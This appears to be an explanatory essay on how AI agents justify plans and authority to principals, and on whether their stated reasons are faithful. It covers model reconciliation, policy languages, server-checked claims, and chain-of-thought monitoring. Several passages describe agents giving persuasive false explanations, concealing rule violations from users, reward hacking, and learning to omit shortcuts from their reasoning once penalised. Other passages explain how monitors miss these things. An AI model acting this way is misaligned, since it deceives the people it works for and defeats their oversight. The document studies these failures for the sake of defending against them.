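The shortest explanation can also leave out what the principal would most want to know before approving the plan. Suppose the hosted service keeps a copy of everything for 30 days. This does not change the cost of any plan, so the search for the smallest set of corrections will never include it. If the principal attached a cost of 5 to any disclosure outside the building, the hosted plan would come to 15 in the assistant's model, and splitting the file, at 14, would be the better plan. Fox and colleagues foresee that the user and the planner may disagree because they judge plans by different measures, and think the planner can then answer by pointing out the difference.

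### How people used the corrections

The 2018 paper by Chakraborti and colleagues reports two experiments set in a damaged building, where a robot works inside and a commander outside has an outdated map. In one, 22 people played the robot and explained 12 plans by marking changes on the commander's map. Twelve participants only had to show that the plan was correct and optimal, and they mostly marked every difference between the maps. The other ten also had to use as little information as possible, and they mostly produced the same minimal explanations as the algorithm. Participants in both groups were more convinced that map corrections were necessary than that they were sufficient, and many added comments in their own words.

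In the other experiment, 27 people played the commander. They saw a plan, could ask for explanations, and had to judge whether the plan was the best available or merely workable. They earned 50 points for a correct judgement and lost 20 for a wrong one and 5 for each explanation. Those who asked for explanations judged most of the plans correctly, and most participants found the explanations helpful and easy to understand.

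People can evidently use corrections to work out whether a plan is good, at least on a small map, but every correction the commanders saw was true. Under the rules, they would lose 400 points for accepting a plan that could not work. The experimenters never showed them one, so they had no chance to catch a bad plan that came with a persuasive explanation.

### Guessing what the person believes

The 2017 algorithm takes M_person as an input, written in the same formal language as M_agent. Nobody has such a model for a real principal, so the agent has to guess. If the assistant wrongly assumes that the principal knows the file size, it will leave that out and explain something else. Even if the agent guesses correctly, there may be several explanations of the same length. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2020)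 cites evidence that users value some of these more than others.

The algorithm also assumes that the person can plan as well as the machine. The 2020 survey treats limited planning ability as a separate problem, since someone may have all the facts and still be unable to work out which plan is best. The commander experiment hints at this problem, because participants asked for an explanation about a third of the time even when the plan was already the best one on their own map. They had nothing to correct and would have needed help comparing plans.

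One approach is to let the person dispute the explanation. Contrastive questions require a shared vocabulary for actions and objects, but no model of the user. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) describes RADAR, a planning assistant that lets users reject individual corrections. In a firefighting exercise, a commander asks why the plan repeatedly includes notifying the fire chief. RADAR replies that someone must alert the chief before sending out rescuers or large engines. The commander accepts the requirement for rescuers but rejects the one for engines, so RADAR revises its own model and produces a new plan.

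This works well when the user knows the facts better than the program does. It would work badly if the requirement about engines were a standing order, because the commander's disagreement would remove the order from the plan without giving anyone the authority to ignore it.

### Agents without a declared model

Fox and colleagues thought automated planners were well suited to explanation because they work from explicit models and choose actions by a repeatable procedure that their programmers understand. An agent built on a language model usually has neither an explicit model nor such a procedure. It writes its plan as text, without a list of preconditions and costs to compare with the principal's beliefs. A developer can ask the agent for such a list, but what it lists may have played no part in the choice of plan. Sreedharan and colleagues remark that one could even count such after-the-fact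 reconstructions as a form of lying, since the agent never used the model it reports.

However, the explanation does not have to come from the agent. A developer can write down what each tool requires, does and costs, and have a conventional planner compare the agent's plan with the alternatives. From this comparison, the principal could learn that the file really is too big and that splitting it would add 4 to the plan's cost, but not why the language model chose the hosted service. Someone also has to describe the tools accurately and keep the description up to date, which is realistic for a dozen office tools but much less so for an agent that can use any website.

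### Persuasive false corrections

In model reconciliation, the agent may only make corrections that agree with its own model. If a designer drops this condition, the same search finds the shortest falsehood that makes the plan look right. Suppose the file does fit the local tool, but the assistant prefers the hosted service for some other reason. "The file exceeds the limit" is still the shortest way to persuade the principal, and it reads the same as it would if it were true. Sreedharan and colleagues observe that allowing falsehoods gives the search many more possibilities to go through, so honest explanations may be easier to compute. This is a weak safeguard, especially with a language model that can propose plausible falsehoods without an exhaustive search.

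Some researchers have asked whether an AI system should ever be allowed to mislead someone with a false explanation. Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2018), in *Algorithms for the Greater Good!*, put the question to 147 people, who imagined searching a building after an earthquake. One group imagined misleading a human teammate, another judged a robot that misled a human, and a third imagined misleading a robot. In one scenario, a searcher takes a roundabout route because rubble blocks several passages. Explaining this truthfully means listing all the rubble, whereas falsely saying that one door is blocked would satisfy the teammate at once.

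Across the scenarios, opinions were split for and against. People were most tolerant of the false explanation when it was given to a robot, with about 60% approving. They were even more comfortable with a true statement that had played no part in choosing the route. Only 15% of those with a human teammate objected to that, and support was higher when a robot did the explaining. Many people seem willing to accept an accurate explanation that doesn't give the actual reason for a choice.

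The argument for white lies is that they help the team. Chakraborti and Kambhampati compare this with doctors who withhold bad news, and ask what a patient is consenting to if the doctor has not told the whole truth. They mention a 2004 case in which a court found against a surgeon who had not disclosed a 1–2% risk of paralysis, without requiring the patient to prove that she would have refused the operation. They also describe a cumulative harm, in which people who know that such lies are common stop believing true explanations as well. The objection about consent applies fully to an agent that gets approval for an upload by giving a false reason.

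Corrections are easier to check than a fluent paragraph of reasons because each one is a short claim about a particular fact. A program can look up the size of the file and the limit of the tool, much as the server in Zhu and Wang's design compares an agent's claims with facts it holds independently. Costs are harder to check. If splitting the file costs 3 but the assistant's model puts it at 9, the hosted plan will rank higher even though every statement about the file is true.

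## Explaining what authorises an action and what forbids it

If an assistant claims that a file is too big for the local tool, a program can check the file. A claim to be authorised is harder to check because it refers to a decision that somebody made earlier, often with conditions, and that decision may have changed since. The principal has to know which decision the assistant means and which other rules apply to the action.

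For mailing the report to Alice, a full explanation would have seven parts. The table fills them in with invented details.

| Part | What the assistant would state |
|---|---|
| Who granted the authority | The head of finance, who controls these records |
| The rule relied on | Staff may send a reviewed report to a recipient the head of finance has named |
| Scope | One report, based on the approved records, to Alice |
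| Conditions | The reviewer has passed the draft, and nobody has changed it since |
| Expiry | The grant ends at 6 p.m. on Friday |
| Outstanding obligations | The assistant still has to delete its working copies |
| Prohibitions considered | Confidential reports may not leave the company, except under the rule above |

Prohibitions are the hardest part to explain correctly. An assistant that quotes only the rule authorising an action can mislead even when the quotation is accurate, because another rule may override it. If the assistant also lists prohibitions, the list covers only those it identified. A program that checks every rule in a written policy can produce the complete list if someone has written the policy in a form the program can process.

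### When the rules are silent

Gelfond and Lobo designed such a form in 2008, the Authorization and Obligation Policy Language (AOPL). As Inclezan (2023), in *An ASP Framework for the Refinement of Authorization and Obligation Policies*, explains, a rule in this language can permit an action, prohibit it, or oblige the agent to perform it or refrain from it. Strict rules have no exceptions. Defeasible rules hold "normally", and the policy's author can rank one defeasible rule above another. Part of the policy for Alice's report might look like this, where P is a recipient and ¬ means "not":

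- r₁: normally ¬permitted(send(report, P)) if confidential(report)
- r₂: normally permitted(send(report, P)) if reviewed(report), named(P)
- prefer(r₂, r₁)

Before the review, r₂'s condition is false, so r₁ forbids sending the confidential report to anyone. After the review, r₂ takes precedence for Alice, but r₁ still forbids sending the report to Bob. Sending the report to Alice can therefore be forbidden at noon and authorised at one o'clock, so the assistant has to state the conditions and whether they hold at that moment.

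These rules don't cover telling Bob that the report exists. Gelfond and Lobo call an action strongly compliant if the policy implies that it is permitted, and weakly compliant if the policy does not imply that it is forbidden. Mailing the reviewed report to Alice meets both standards, but telling Bob about it meets only the weak one. An assistant that describes an action as "compliant with company policy" could mean either.

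Whether an agent must show that an action is permitted, or only that nothing forbids it, depends on whose authority it is using. Drivers don't need a rule permitting each turn, because traffic law works mostly by prohibition. An agent working under a grant has only the authority that the principal handed over, so it has to ask before taking any action the grant doesn't cover. Suppose a company wrote its policy before anyone there had heard of hosted services. An agent planning to upload data to one could truthfully say that no rule forbids the upload, but only because nobody had decided whether to allow it.

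In 2023, Harders and Inclezan built planning agents with several ways of treating actions that no rule covers, which Tummala and Inclezan (2025) summarise in *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance*. In "safe" mode, an agent looks first for the plan with the highest share of explicitly permitted actions, and then for a short one. In "normal" mode, it looks first for a short plan. The agent takes no forbidden action in either mode, but it may take actions that no rule covers. An agent authorised to take only explicitly permitted actions could therefore exceed its authority even in safe mode, which prefers such actions but does not require them. The principal could catch this if the explanation marked every step that is not explicitly permitted.

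### When the rules conflict

Inclezan discusses an army policy that Gelfond and Lobo used as an example. One rule bars a military officer from commanding a mission that the officer authorised, and another allows a colonel to do so. If both rules are strict, a program that applies them can't reach a consistent conclusion about a colonel who has authorised a mission. Gelfond and Lobo assumed that both rules allowed exceptions and ranked the colonels' rule higher.

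This reading is sensible, but Inclezan objects that it leaves the choice to a programmer, who may know less about the army than the policy's author does. Inclezan's program attaches the original English sentence to each formal rule. It identifies which two sentences conflict and in what circumstances, then refers the problem back to the policy's author.

If both rules are defeasible and nobody has ranked them, the logic supports two conclusions, one that permits the colonel to command the mission and one that forbids it. An agent could quote a genuine rule in support of either. Read literally, the definition would even make commanding the mission weakly compliant, because only one of the two conclusions forbids it. An explanation can therefore cite a real, current and relevant rule and still hide an unresolved conflict.

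A duty can also conflict with a prohibition. Inclezan adds a rule that officers must command a mission if a superior orders them to. An officer who authorised a mission and is then ordered to command it must do what the policy forbids. An office assistant could face the same conflict if the principal banned all copies outside the building and a company rule required a copy in an off-site archive. Explaining the plan better won't resolve this. The assistant can name the two rules and who made them, but someone with authority over both has to decide.

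### Explaining a choice by the rules the alternative would break

Sometimes every available plan breaks a rule. Tummala and Inclezan attach penalties to rules so that an agent in an emergency can choose the least serious violation. In one of their examples, a self-driving car takes a short cut through a "do not enter" street, which carries a penalty of 3 points. Driving the last stretch at 65 mph, where the limit is 45, adds another 3. An earlier version of the planner ignored policies in emergencies and compared plans only by their number of steps, so it rated the fast and slow versions of this route equally. With penalties, the planner ranks the slow version higher.

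Driving slowly down a closed street is still a violation, and an explanation should present it as one. A low penalty does not authorise it. Someone who can waive the rule should decide whether a rescue justifies driving there.

Merhout and Inclezan (2026), in *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents*, use penalties to answer contrastive questions. Their program schedules hospital nurses under 20 policies, most of which record individual preferences. When a user asks why it made an assignment, the program forbids that assignment, runs the scheduler again and looks at which policies the new schedule breaks. Asked why a nurse called Zelda had 3 February 2024 off, it gives an explanation that amounts to this:

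> If Zelda did not have 3 February off, every possible schedule would break the policy that her first day off each week must be a Saturday.

A manager who knows that Zelda now prefers Sundays can immediately see what is wrong. But the explanation covers only some of the seven parts, and doesn't state who recorded the preference or when. "Must" is also too strong, because breaking this rule carries a penalty of 3 points, while the penalty for leaving a shift one nurse short is 6. The scheduler would therefore take away Zelda's Saturday to avoid leaving the shift short.

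A more serious problem appears when the user asks why another nurse, Howard, did not have the day shift on 8 February. Howard has no recorded preferences, so the program has to search through everyone else's to see whether he would fit. The search can go on indefinitely, so the program stops after five seconds without a new result and uses the latest schedule it has found. In that schedule, a nurse called Yanni works nights although she prefers days.

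The explanation again states that every possible schedule would break a policy, but the search was unfinished and did not establish this. A note adds that other schedules may break different policies, but it doesn't mention that some schedule might break none.

Merhout and Inclezan showed both explanations to 12 people. Nine found Zelda's explanation clear on first reading, and nine found Howard's clear. Five wanted more information about Howard's case and three about Zelda's. The researchers asked people how well they understood the explanations, but did not test whether they would notice one that relied on an outdated rule.

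### Claims that a server can check

The scheduler can explain itself this way because its policies and decisions are in the same formal language. An agent built on a language model writes prose, so Zhu and Wang have it fill in a form that a server can check. The entries are typed claims, meaning each field accepts only certain kinds of values.

Take the upload of the expense records to the hosted service, and assume that the principal has agreed to it. The agent first proposes the tool call and fills in the form. The server then looks up its current records. One of these is an intent certificate, which sets out what the user's request covers. The server goes through the fields one at a time:

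| Field | The assistant's claim | What the server compares it with |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Export records for a summary | The purposes and operations in the intent certificate |
| Tool | The hosted summariser | The register of tools and the list of tools allowed for this task |
| Policy basis | The rule that allows outside processing with consent | The policy now in force |
| Expected effect | Up to 50 records, with three fields each, go to the hosted service | The actual tool call and the limits in the certificate |
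| Risk | High | The server's own rating |
| Uncertainty | Low | Nothing, though a claim of high uncertainty leads to a review |
| Untrusted sources | One record from an outside supplier | The server's record of untrusted material the assistant has read |

For quantities, the server applies the test

b(x) ≤ b(e) ≤ b(C),

where x is the content of the tool call, e the explanation and C the certificate. Suppose the call contains 40 records, the explanation declares up to 50 and the certificate allows 60. Since 40 ≤ 50 ≤ 60, the claim passes. If the explanation declared only 30, it would understate the upload, and the server would deny the call. It would also deny a declaration of 80, even though only 40 records would leave the building. If the call contained 70 records, no declaration could pass, because it would have to be at least 70 and at most 60.

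The test for the fields in each record is similar:

F(x) ⊆ F(e) ⊆ F(C).

For example, an assistant's call might include dates and amounts, while its explanation declares dates, amounts and suppliers, and its certificate allows those three plus departments. The claim passes because the explanation covers everything in the call and the certificate allows everything in the explanation. If the assistant adds bank account numbers to the call, the claim fails whether or not the explanation declares them. Without them, the explanation no longer covers the call, and with them, it exceeds the certificate.

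Each comparison leads to one of three outcomes, in order of strictness: allow, review or deny. A wrong tool, destination or quantity leads to denial, as does failing to mention an untrusted source. Missing evidence or an understated risk leads to review. High-risk tools always require a review, even if every claim is correct. The final decision is

d\* = max{d₀, d_E, d_X},

where d₀ is the decision of the ordinary access controls, d_E the result of the claim check, and d_X the decision of any further controls on the action's effects. Taking the strictest of the three means that nothing the assistant writes can loosen the other controls.

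The form also identifies the intent, policy and tool call by digest, a short fingerprint that changes if the record changes. If the company replaces its policy while the assistant is working, the old fingerprint no longer matches and the server denies the call. After a person reviews and approves a request, it should be compared again with current records, since the grant may have lapsed while the request was waiting. Zhu and Wang have not yet tested this step, because they tested the system only up to the point where it creates drafts.

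Zhu and Wang wrote 136 scenarios, 17 versions of each of eight tasks, such as creating an expense or deleting a record. Of these, 96 contained a contradiction that should lead to denial, and the server denied all 96. When the agent only had to justify its action in prose, 60 of the 96 got through. When it had to fill in the form but the server did not check the contents, 55 got through. The form evidently adds little by itself, and most of the benefit comes from the comparisons. But Zhu and Wang wrote both the rules and the expected answers, so the perfect score shows only that the program follows its rules. It does not show that the rules cover the contradictions that would arise in practice.

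The agreement was much weaker when language models wrote the claims. Zhu and Wang gave four open-weight models 12 invented tasks, twice each, and supplied the format and the server's current facts. They later ran the saved claims through the latest version of the checker. It gave the expected outcome for 70 of 96 first attempts, 65 of 96 retries after feedback, and 17 of 32 attempts to repair claims that the researchers had deliberately spoiled.

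Part of the shortfall came from failed calls to one model's provider. In the original run, two models got the expected outcome on every first attempt, while another usually produced claims that the program could not process. A good enough model can therefore fill in the form when it has all the facts, but gathering them during a real task is harder. The errors were also on the safe side, as the server allowed none of the 64 attempts it should have denied. Badly written claims lead to unnecessary refusals and reviews, which may be tolerable for an expense report but will annoy people if they happen every day.

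Zhu and Wang also used 12 attacks, adapted from the AgentDojo benchmark, on a simulated banking assistant. The existing controls held all 12 for review because the attacks involved high-risk actions. The claim check denied them outright, so a tired reviewer could not approve them by mistake.

The study had no human participants, so it did not test how reviewers handle the cases that reach them. An operator might see the code "record_bound_mismatch" and not realise that the assistant had understated how many records would leave the company. Zhu and Wang warn that a "verified" label may make operators more confident even when the server's own facts are wrong. If the intent certificate misrepresents the request, the assistant's claims can match the certificate and the upload will still be something the principal never wanted. The form also lets the assistant declare whether an untrusted document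 influenced its decision. The server records the answer but does not rely on it, because it cannot check what influenced the model.

### A proposed standard for declaring intent

A proposal submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, gives more weight to what the agent reports about itself. *The Intent Declaration Primitive (IDP) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026) would have an agent declare its goal, the basis for its decision and its confidence, from 0 to 1, before every action. A separate component would sign and store this declaration before deciding whether to allow the action. The document is an Internet-Draft, a work in progress that expires on 30 December 2026, not an adopted standard.

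An earlier revision by Sato includes a sample policy that allows an agent to close a booking if it declares a confidence of at least 0.8, but under Zhu and Wang's rules, declared confidence can never count in favour of allowing an action. Sato's current revision warns against granting extra privileges on the basis of confidence alone, and proposes an alert if more than 40% of an agent's high-confidence requests are denied or referred to a person. Sato acknowledges that a compromised agent could submit a false declaration. The benefit of requiring declarations is that they leave a record the agent cannot rewrite after something goes wrong.

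### Authority passed from one agent to another

In the report example, the assistant gives the draft to a reviewing agent, which may belong to another company. That agent also needs to know what it may do and on whose authority. *Intent Token* (Williams, 2026), another Internet-Draft, proposes a signed, time-limited authorisation that is passed down the chain of agents. No agent can receive more authority than the previous one was allowed to grant. If the assistant may share only the draft, the reviewing agent cannot gain access to the archive by claiming that the assistant gave it permission. The signed record can establish who granted the authority, what it covers and when it expires.

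A delegation chain does not explain why an earlier agent thought an action was within the authority it was given. Bhatia and Neuman point out that these chains preserve what somebody authorised, but not how confident an agent was in its interpretation. For example, a principal might write "get someone to look it over" about a draft, and the assistant might take "someone" to include an outside firm. The firm's agent then receives a valid permission to read the draft, but has no way of knowing that the permission depends on a generous reading of the principal's instruction.

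The assistant could attach a score, such as a 90% estimate that sharing the draft matches the principal's intent. Bhatia and Neuman argue that a bare score like this should not cross a company boundary. They see three options for the agent that receives it:

- It can trust the number, and so accept a judgement that another company's agent made by different standards.
- It can judge the matter afresh, but it usually lacks the original conversation.
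- It can ask for the evidence, but then one company has to send its internal records to another.

They conclude that a bare score is worse than no score if the receiving agent simply trusts it. Without a score, the agent at least has to recognise that it lacks context. A number looks like data that somebody has checked, and engineers may treat it as fact.

Banks can use credit scores from outside agencies without seeing every bill a customer has paid, because they can later compare the scores with who repaid their loans. Nobody has a comparable record of what principals really intended, so the receiving company cannot find out whether this assistant's 90% is reliable. The objection is weaker within one company, where a shared authority may be able to see the whole chain.

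Bhatia and Neuman argue that the sender should either drop the score or attach a summary of the evidence that doesn't expose the underlying records. They conjecture that such a summary is impossible, but they don't know.

They also describe a case in which the limits were clear but the user still lost money. A user asks an assistant to rent a flat, allowing it to pay a holding deposit and send only the documents the application requires. The assistant pays the deposit, and then the letting agency's agent demands the user's complete bank history and biometric identification. A monitor correctly stops the process because the demand exceeds what the assistant is permitted to send. The user loses the deposit and gets a generic error message.

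The monitor could have reported which limit the demand exceeded, but the user also needed to know that stopping would forfeit the deposit. Somebody handling the rental themselves could have negotiated, or decided that the flat was worth the loss of privacy. Bhatia and Neuman argue that the system should put this choice to the user before it stops. They also want any permission that can incur a cost to include instructions for undoing the damage where possible, such as cancelling a pending charge. Those instructions would not recover a forfeited deposit, so the user has to hear about that loss in time to decide.

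## Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

A program can check many limits without knowing why the agent acted. An $80 payment is within a $100 cap even if the agent gives a silly reason for it. Permission to read the expense records "only for this report" is harder to check because it depends on the agent's purpose. The agent might open a file to prepare the report, or because it was following an instruction, planted in another record, to look for bank details. The log entry would be the same in both cases. The principal can replace part of the purpose with a checkable limit, such as a ban on copying the records into anything but the report, but checking for copies won't detect whether something in the records influenced a later decision.

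Knowing an agent's reasons also helps predict what it will do when circumstances change. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites the example of a program rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the program learned to run right rather than to look for the coin. Similarly, an assistant may keep records in the building because the principal forbade uploads, or because the local tool is faster. The principal will see no difference until the local tool slows down, when an assistant that chose it for speed may start uploading records.

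*Do models say what they learn?* describes training a small chat model to decide loan applications by a biased rule, such as approving every Canadian applicant. The model learned to decide entirely by nationality or gender but rarely cited either as a factor in its reasoning. An auditor could expose the rule by submitting many applications that differ only in nationality, but a principal reviewing a single plan has no such set of cases to compare.

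### Legible, monitorable and faithful

A model's chain of thought is the reasoning it writes before it answers or acts. Suppose the assistant in the earlier example writes there that it will use the hosted service for accuracy, when a planted line steered it to that choice. Its reasoning is legible because anyone can follow it, but it is not faithful because it doesn't give the real reason for the choice.

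The reasoning may still be useful. Monitorability is how well an observer can predict properties of a model's behaviour from its chain of thought or other visible signals, and it can differ from one property to another. Anyone who reads this passage in time can see that an upload is coming and stop it, but won't learn that an attacker is behind it.

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured how far readable reasoning differs from reasoning that matters. They stopped a model after each step of its reasoning on a maths problem, had it continue 50 times from that point, and counted how often it reached its original answer. The importance of a step *a*, after the reasoning *s* that came before it, is

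A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

where V(s) is the probability of reaching that answer without committing to the step and Q(s, a) the probability once the step is in place. In one geometry problem, the model twice stopped to look for a mistake, in very similar words. One check did not change the probability at all. The other found a sign error and raised it from about 52% to 94%.

Du and colleagues then asked language models to pick out the important steps from the text alone. The more capable models did better than a simple baseline but fell well short of the limit set by measurement noise. A model trained for this task improved a lot on reasoning that ended in a wrong answer, but much less when the answer was right. A principal who reads a chain of thought and feels sure which sentence determined the outcome may well be mistaken.

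### Testing for faithfulness

Nobody has a list of a model's true reasons to compare with its stated ones, although researchers can look for some of them in its internal activity. Most tests therefore change something and observe the effect. In a cue test, researchers ask a question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours answer B. If the model switches to B when given the hint, the hint caused the switch. The faithfulness rate is the share of such cases in which the model acknowledges the hint in its reasoning.

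Researchers can also test whether the stated reasoning affects the answer by editing it. They cut the reasoning short or insert a mistake, then let the model finish. If the answer stays the same, the edited passage probably did little to produce it.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts how both methods became prominent in 2023. Turpin and colleagues showed that models followed hints that they never mentioned in their explanations. Lanham and colleagues edited the reasoning of Claude models and found that the reasoning's effect on the answer varied widely across tasks. Those results predate reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering.

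Chen and colleagues used six kinds of hint to test two reasoning models in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025). By Young's account, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answer only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so a long explanation is not evidence of a faithful one. Further training that rewarded correct answers improved the rates modestly before the improvement levelled off. When training taught a model to exploit hints for reward, it mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

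These figures cover only cases in which a hint changed the answer, so they don't mean that three quarters of Claude's reasoning was false. They also describe old models. Young tested the same kinds of hint on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, including DeepSeek-R1 again. Across 41,832 runs, the rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did.

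The rate also depends on how acknowledgements are classified. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. A difference of a few points between two models therefore means little, though the choice of classification method can hardly explain the gap between 40% and 90%.

Models also acknowledge some kinds of hint more often than others. They acknowledged only 35.5% of the hints that appealed to consistency, and 53.9% of those that appealed to somebody's opinion. Young also cites a test by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 mentioned 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A model that usually discloses one kind of influence may rarely disclose another, and a test can only cover the influences that researchers thought of planting.

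A principal usually reads the agent's message, which can leave out what is in the chain of thought. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, compared the two in 10,506 cases where a model had followed a misleading hint:

| Where words related to the hint appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Only in the chain of thought | 55.4% |
| In both | 32.3% |
| Only in the answer | 0.5% |
| In neither | 11.8% |

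Searching for keywords is crude because a model's reasoning can mention a professor without showing that the professor's opinion determined the answer. But the answers alone contained no sign of the hint in about two thirds of cases, and access to the reasoning would have revealed it in most of those.

*Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?* describes a similar gap in an agent built from an official tutorial. After a tool returned something unexpected, the agent's behavior diverged from what it told the user. In its chain of thought, it identified an explicit rule and a way to comply with it, broke the rule anyway, and reasoned about concealing this. It then hid the violation in its message to the user. This single case doesn't show how often this happens, but someone reading the chain of thought would have caught the violation.

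### Why unfaithful reasoning can still be useful

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a joint paper by researchers from several AI companies, institutes and universities, argues that a chain of thought can be worth reading even if it is incomplete. It proposes an automated monitor that reads the chain of thought and flags anything suspicious, so that someone can block the action or look into it. The paper argues that such a monitor should work because models have to think out loud on hard enough tasks and tend to do so even when they don't need to.

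The argument about hard tasks rests on the Transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, which produces text one small piece at a time. For each piece, information passes through a fixed number of layers in one direction, and the later layers' results can reach the earlier ones only through the text written so far. A long enough series of dependent steps therefore has to go through the text, much as most people need paper for long multiplication. Korbak and colleagues observe that models, which first learn language from human writing, mostly go on using it as people do, though in principle the words could have meanings that nobody else understands.

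There is good evidence that monitors can use this text. *CoT Monitoring*, a paper by OpenAI researchers, describes a test on the company's most advanced model at the time, which was working as a coding agent during training. The researchers used the weaker GPT-4o to look for reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend. GPT-4o did much better when it could read the agent's reasoning than when it saw only actions and outputs. This is encouraging because people will often need weaker systems to monitor stronger ones.

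The low scores on cue tests barely weaken this argument. Following a professor's hint takes almost no reasoning, so a model doesn't need to write about it. Korbak and colleagues also argue that such tests do not separate what a model must write from what it merely tends to write. Du and colleagues cite other work in which reasoning was more often faithful when the model needed it to succeed. In their own experiments, the models' reasoning nearly always included at least one important step on the hardest problem sets, but did so less often on easy ones.

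But much of what a principal worries about is easy to do. Secretly sabotaging a research project probably requires planning, whereas sending expense records to the wrong service takes one tool call, which the assistant could make without writing anything revealing. Korbak and colleagues accept that some dangerous actions need little reasoning, and that there will be more of them as people trust agents with higher stakes. They also warn that when a model doesn't need to think out loud, harmless-looking reasoning is not strong evidence of safety. A principal therefore has good reason to stop the assistant if its reasoning looks suspicious, but shouldn't give it more authority just because its reasoning looks harmless.

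"Chain of Thought Monitorability: A New and Fragile Opportunity for AI Safety" calls the opportunity to monitor a model's written reasoning fragile because it depends on how developers currently build and train models. Some new designs do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Training that rewards only results may let the text drift away from ordinary English, and training that grades the text itself may make it a less accurate account of the model's reasoning.

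### When training rewards something else

Developers commonly train reasoning models by reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a task, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The scoring program is rarely perfect, so it sometimes rewards behavior the developers didn't intend. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, tested how such rewards affect the model's reasoning.

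They trained two copies of each of three open-weight models on three tasks. The first copy was rewarded for doing what the task required, and the second had a faulty reward for doing something else. Both received identical prompts, so a monitor could not succeed just by spotting a planted hint, as it sometimes can in a cue test. In the table, the hack rate is the share of the second copies' outputs that followed the faulty reward. The last column is a score from 0 to 1 for how well a monitor could detect this from the reasoning.

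| Task | What the task required | What the faulty reward favoured | Hack rate | Monitor's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | Staying within a word limit | Exceeding it | 100% | 0.08 to 0.31 |
| Judging | Equal marks for two answers that people rated equally | Higher marks for the answer from a Gemini model | 93% to 100% | 0.01 to 0.04 |
| Coding | Passing every test | Passing some tests and failing others | 59% to 67% | 0.00 to 0.27 |

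The score comes from *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), by Guan and colleagues, which Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, cite among the evidence that access to the reasoning often makes monitoring substantially better. It rewards a monitor for catching hacks and penalises false alarms:

score = min(1, caught / R) × √(cleared₁ × cleared₀).

"Caught" is the share of the badly rewarded model's hacks that the monitor flags. R is the share of those hacks that are due to the faulty reward, since a properly rewarded model sometimes produces the same result by accident. The terms cleared₁ and cleared₀ are the shares of outputs that aren't hacks and that the monitor lets pass, for the badly rewarded model and the properly rewarded one respectively.

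In an invented example, the badly rewarded copy hacks 60% of the time and the other copy 15%, so R = (0.60 − 0.15) / 0.60 = 0.75. If the monitor catches 30% of the hacks, the first factor is 0.30 / 0.75 = 0.40. If it correctly clears 81% of the innocent outputs from the badly rewarded copy and all the outputs from the other, the second factor is √0.81 = 0.90. The score is then 0.40 × 0.90 = 0.36. A monitor that flagged everything would score zero because it would clear nothing.

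On average, the monitor caught only 18% of the hacks. In the writing task, the models mostly reasoned about how to stay within the limit and then wrote up to three times that amount, so a principal who read only the reasoning would have been reassured. Replacing an older, weaker monitor with a much newer one raised the average score by only 0.09. It did not help on the judging task, where the reasoning rarely mentioned which company's model had written the answer.

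Most training does not reward a model for breaking the instruction in its prompt. Yan and Hewitt therefore repeated the writing task without stating the limit, so that the reward no longer contradicted the prompt. The average score was 0.19, compared with 0.21 when the limit was stated. The results differed by model, and the highest-scoring model tended to list many topics to cover, which revealed that its answer would be long. This kind of failure evidently does not require the reward to contradict the prompt.

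### Penalising the explanation

A developer who finds admissions of cheating in a model's reasoning may want to penalise them. Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning, and *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives an example of why, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. This happened in a small training run that was not part of Gemini 4 Argon or any other production model. The figures come from a passage in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) that *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) reproduces.

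Over the run, features typical of hacking became 26% more common in the model's solutions, while terms associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in its reasoning. Someone who tracked only the wording would therefore have wrongly concluded that the model was cheating less. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the total number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number left unmentioned rose from about 11 to about 46.

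The reason is in the arithmetic of the reward. Suppose a shortcut earns 10 points, an honest attempt earns 6 on average because it sometimes fails, and the penalty for openly discussing a shortcut is 5. (These figures are invented too.)

| What the model does | Points |
|---|---|
| Takes the shortcut and discusses it | 5 |
| Makes an honest attempt | 6 |
| Takes the shortcut without discussing it | 10 |

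The penalty makes honesty score higher than an open shortcut, as the developer intended, but a shortcut the model doesn't mention still scores highest. Because training favours whatever scores best, the model can learn to leave the shortcut out of its explanation and keep taking it, even without intending to deceive. A larger penalty doesn't change this. The developer would have to stop the shortcut from raising the score, for example with better tests, which is often hard because the developer didn't know about the shortcut in the first place.

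Google also looked at a comparable run in which the grader could no longer see the reasoning. In that run, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before. The penalty therefore probably caused the change, although the evidence is only two runs.

Like Google, Anthropic has had such accidents, and Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes several. In the most recent, a technical error exposed about 8% of Claude Mythos's chains of thought to the reward function. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and went unnoticed for a long time. That much exposure may or may not have changed how the models reason, and a customer who relies on an agent's reasoning cannot find out.

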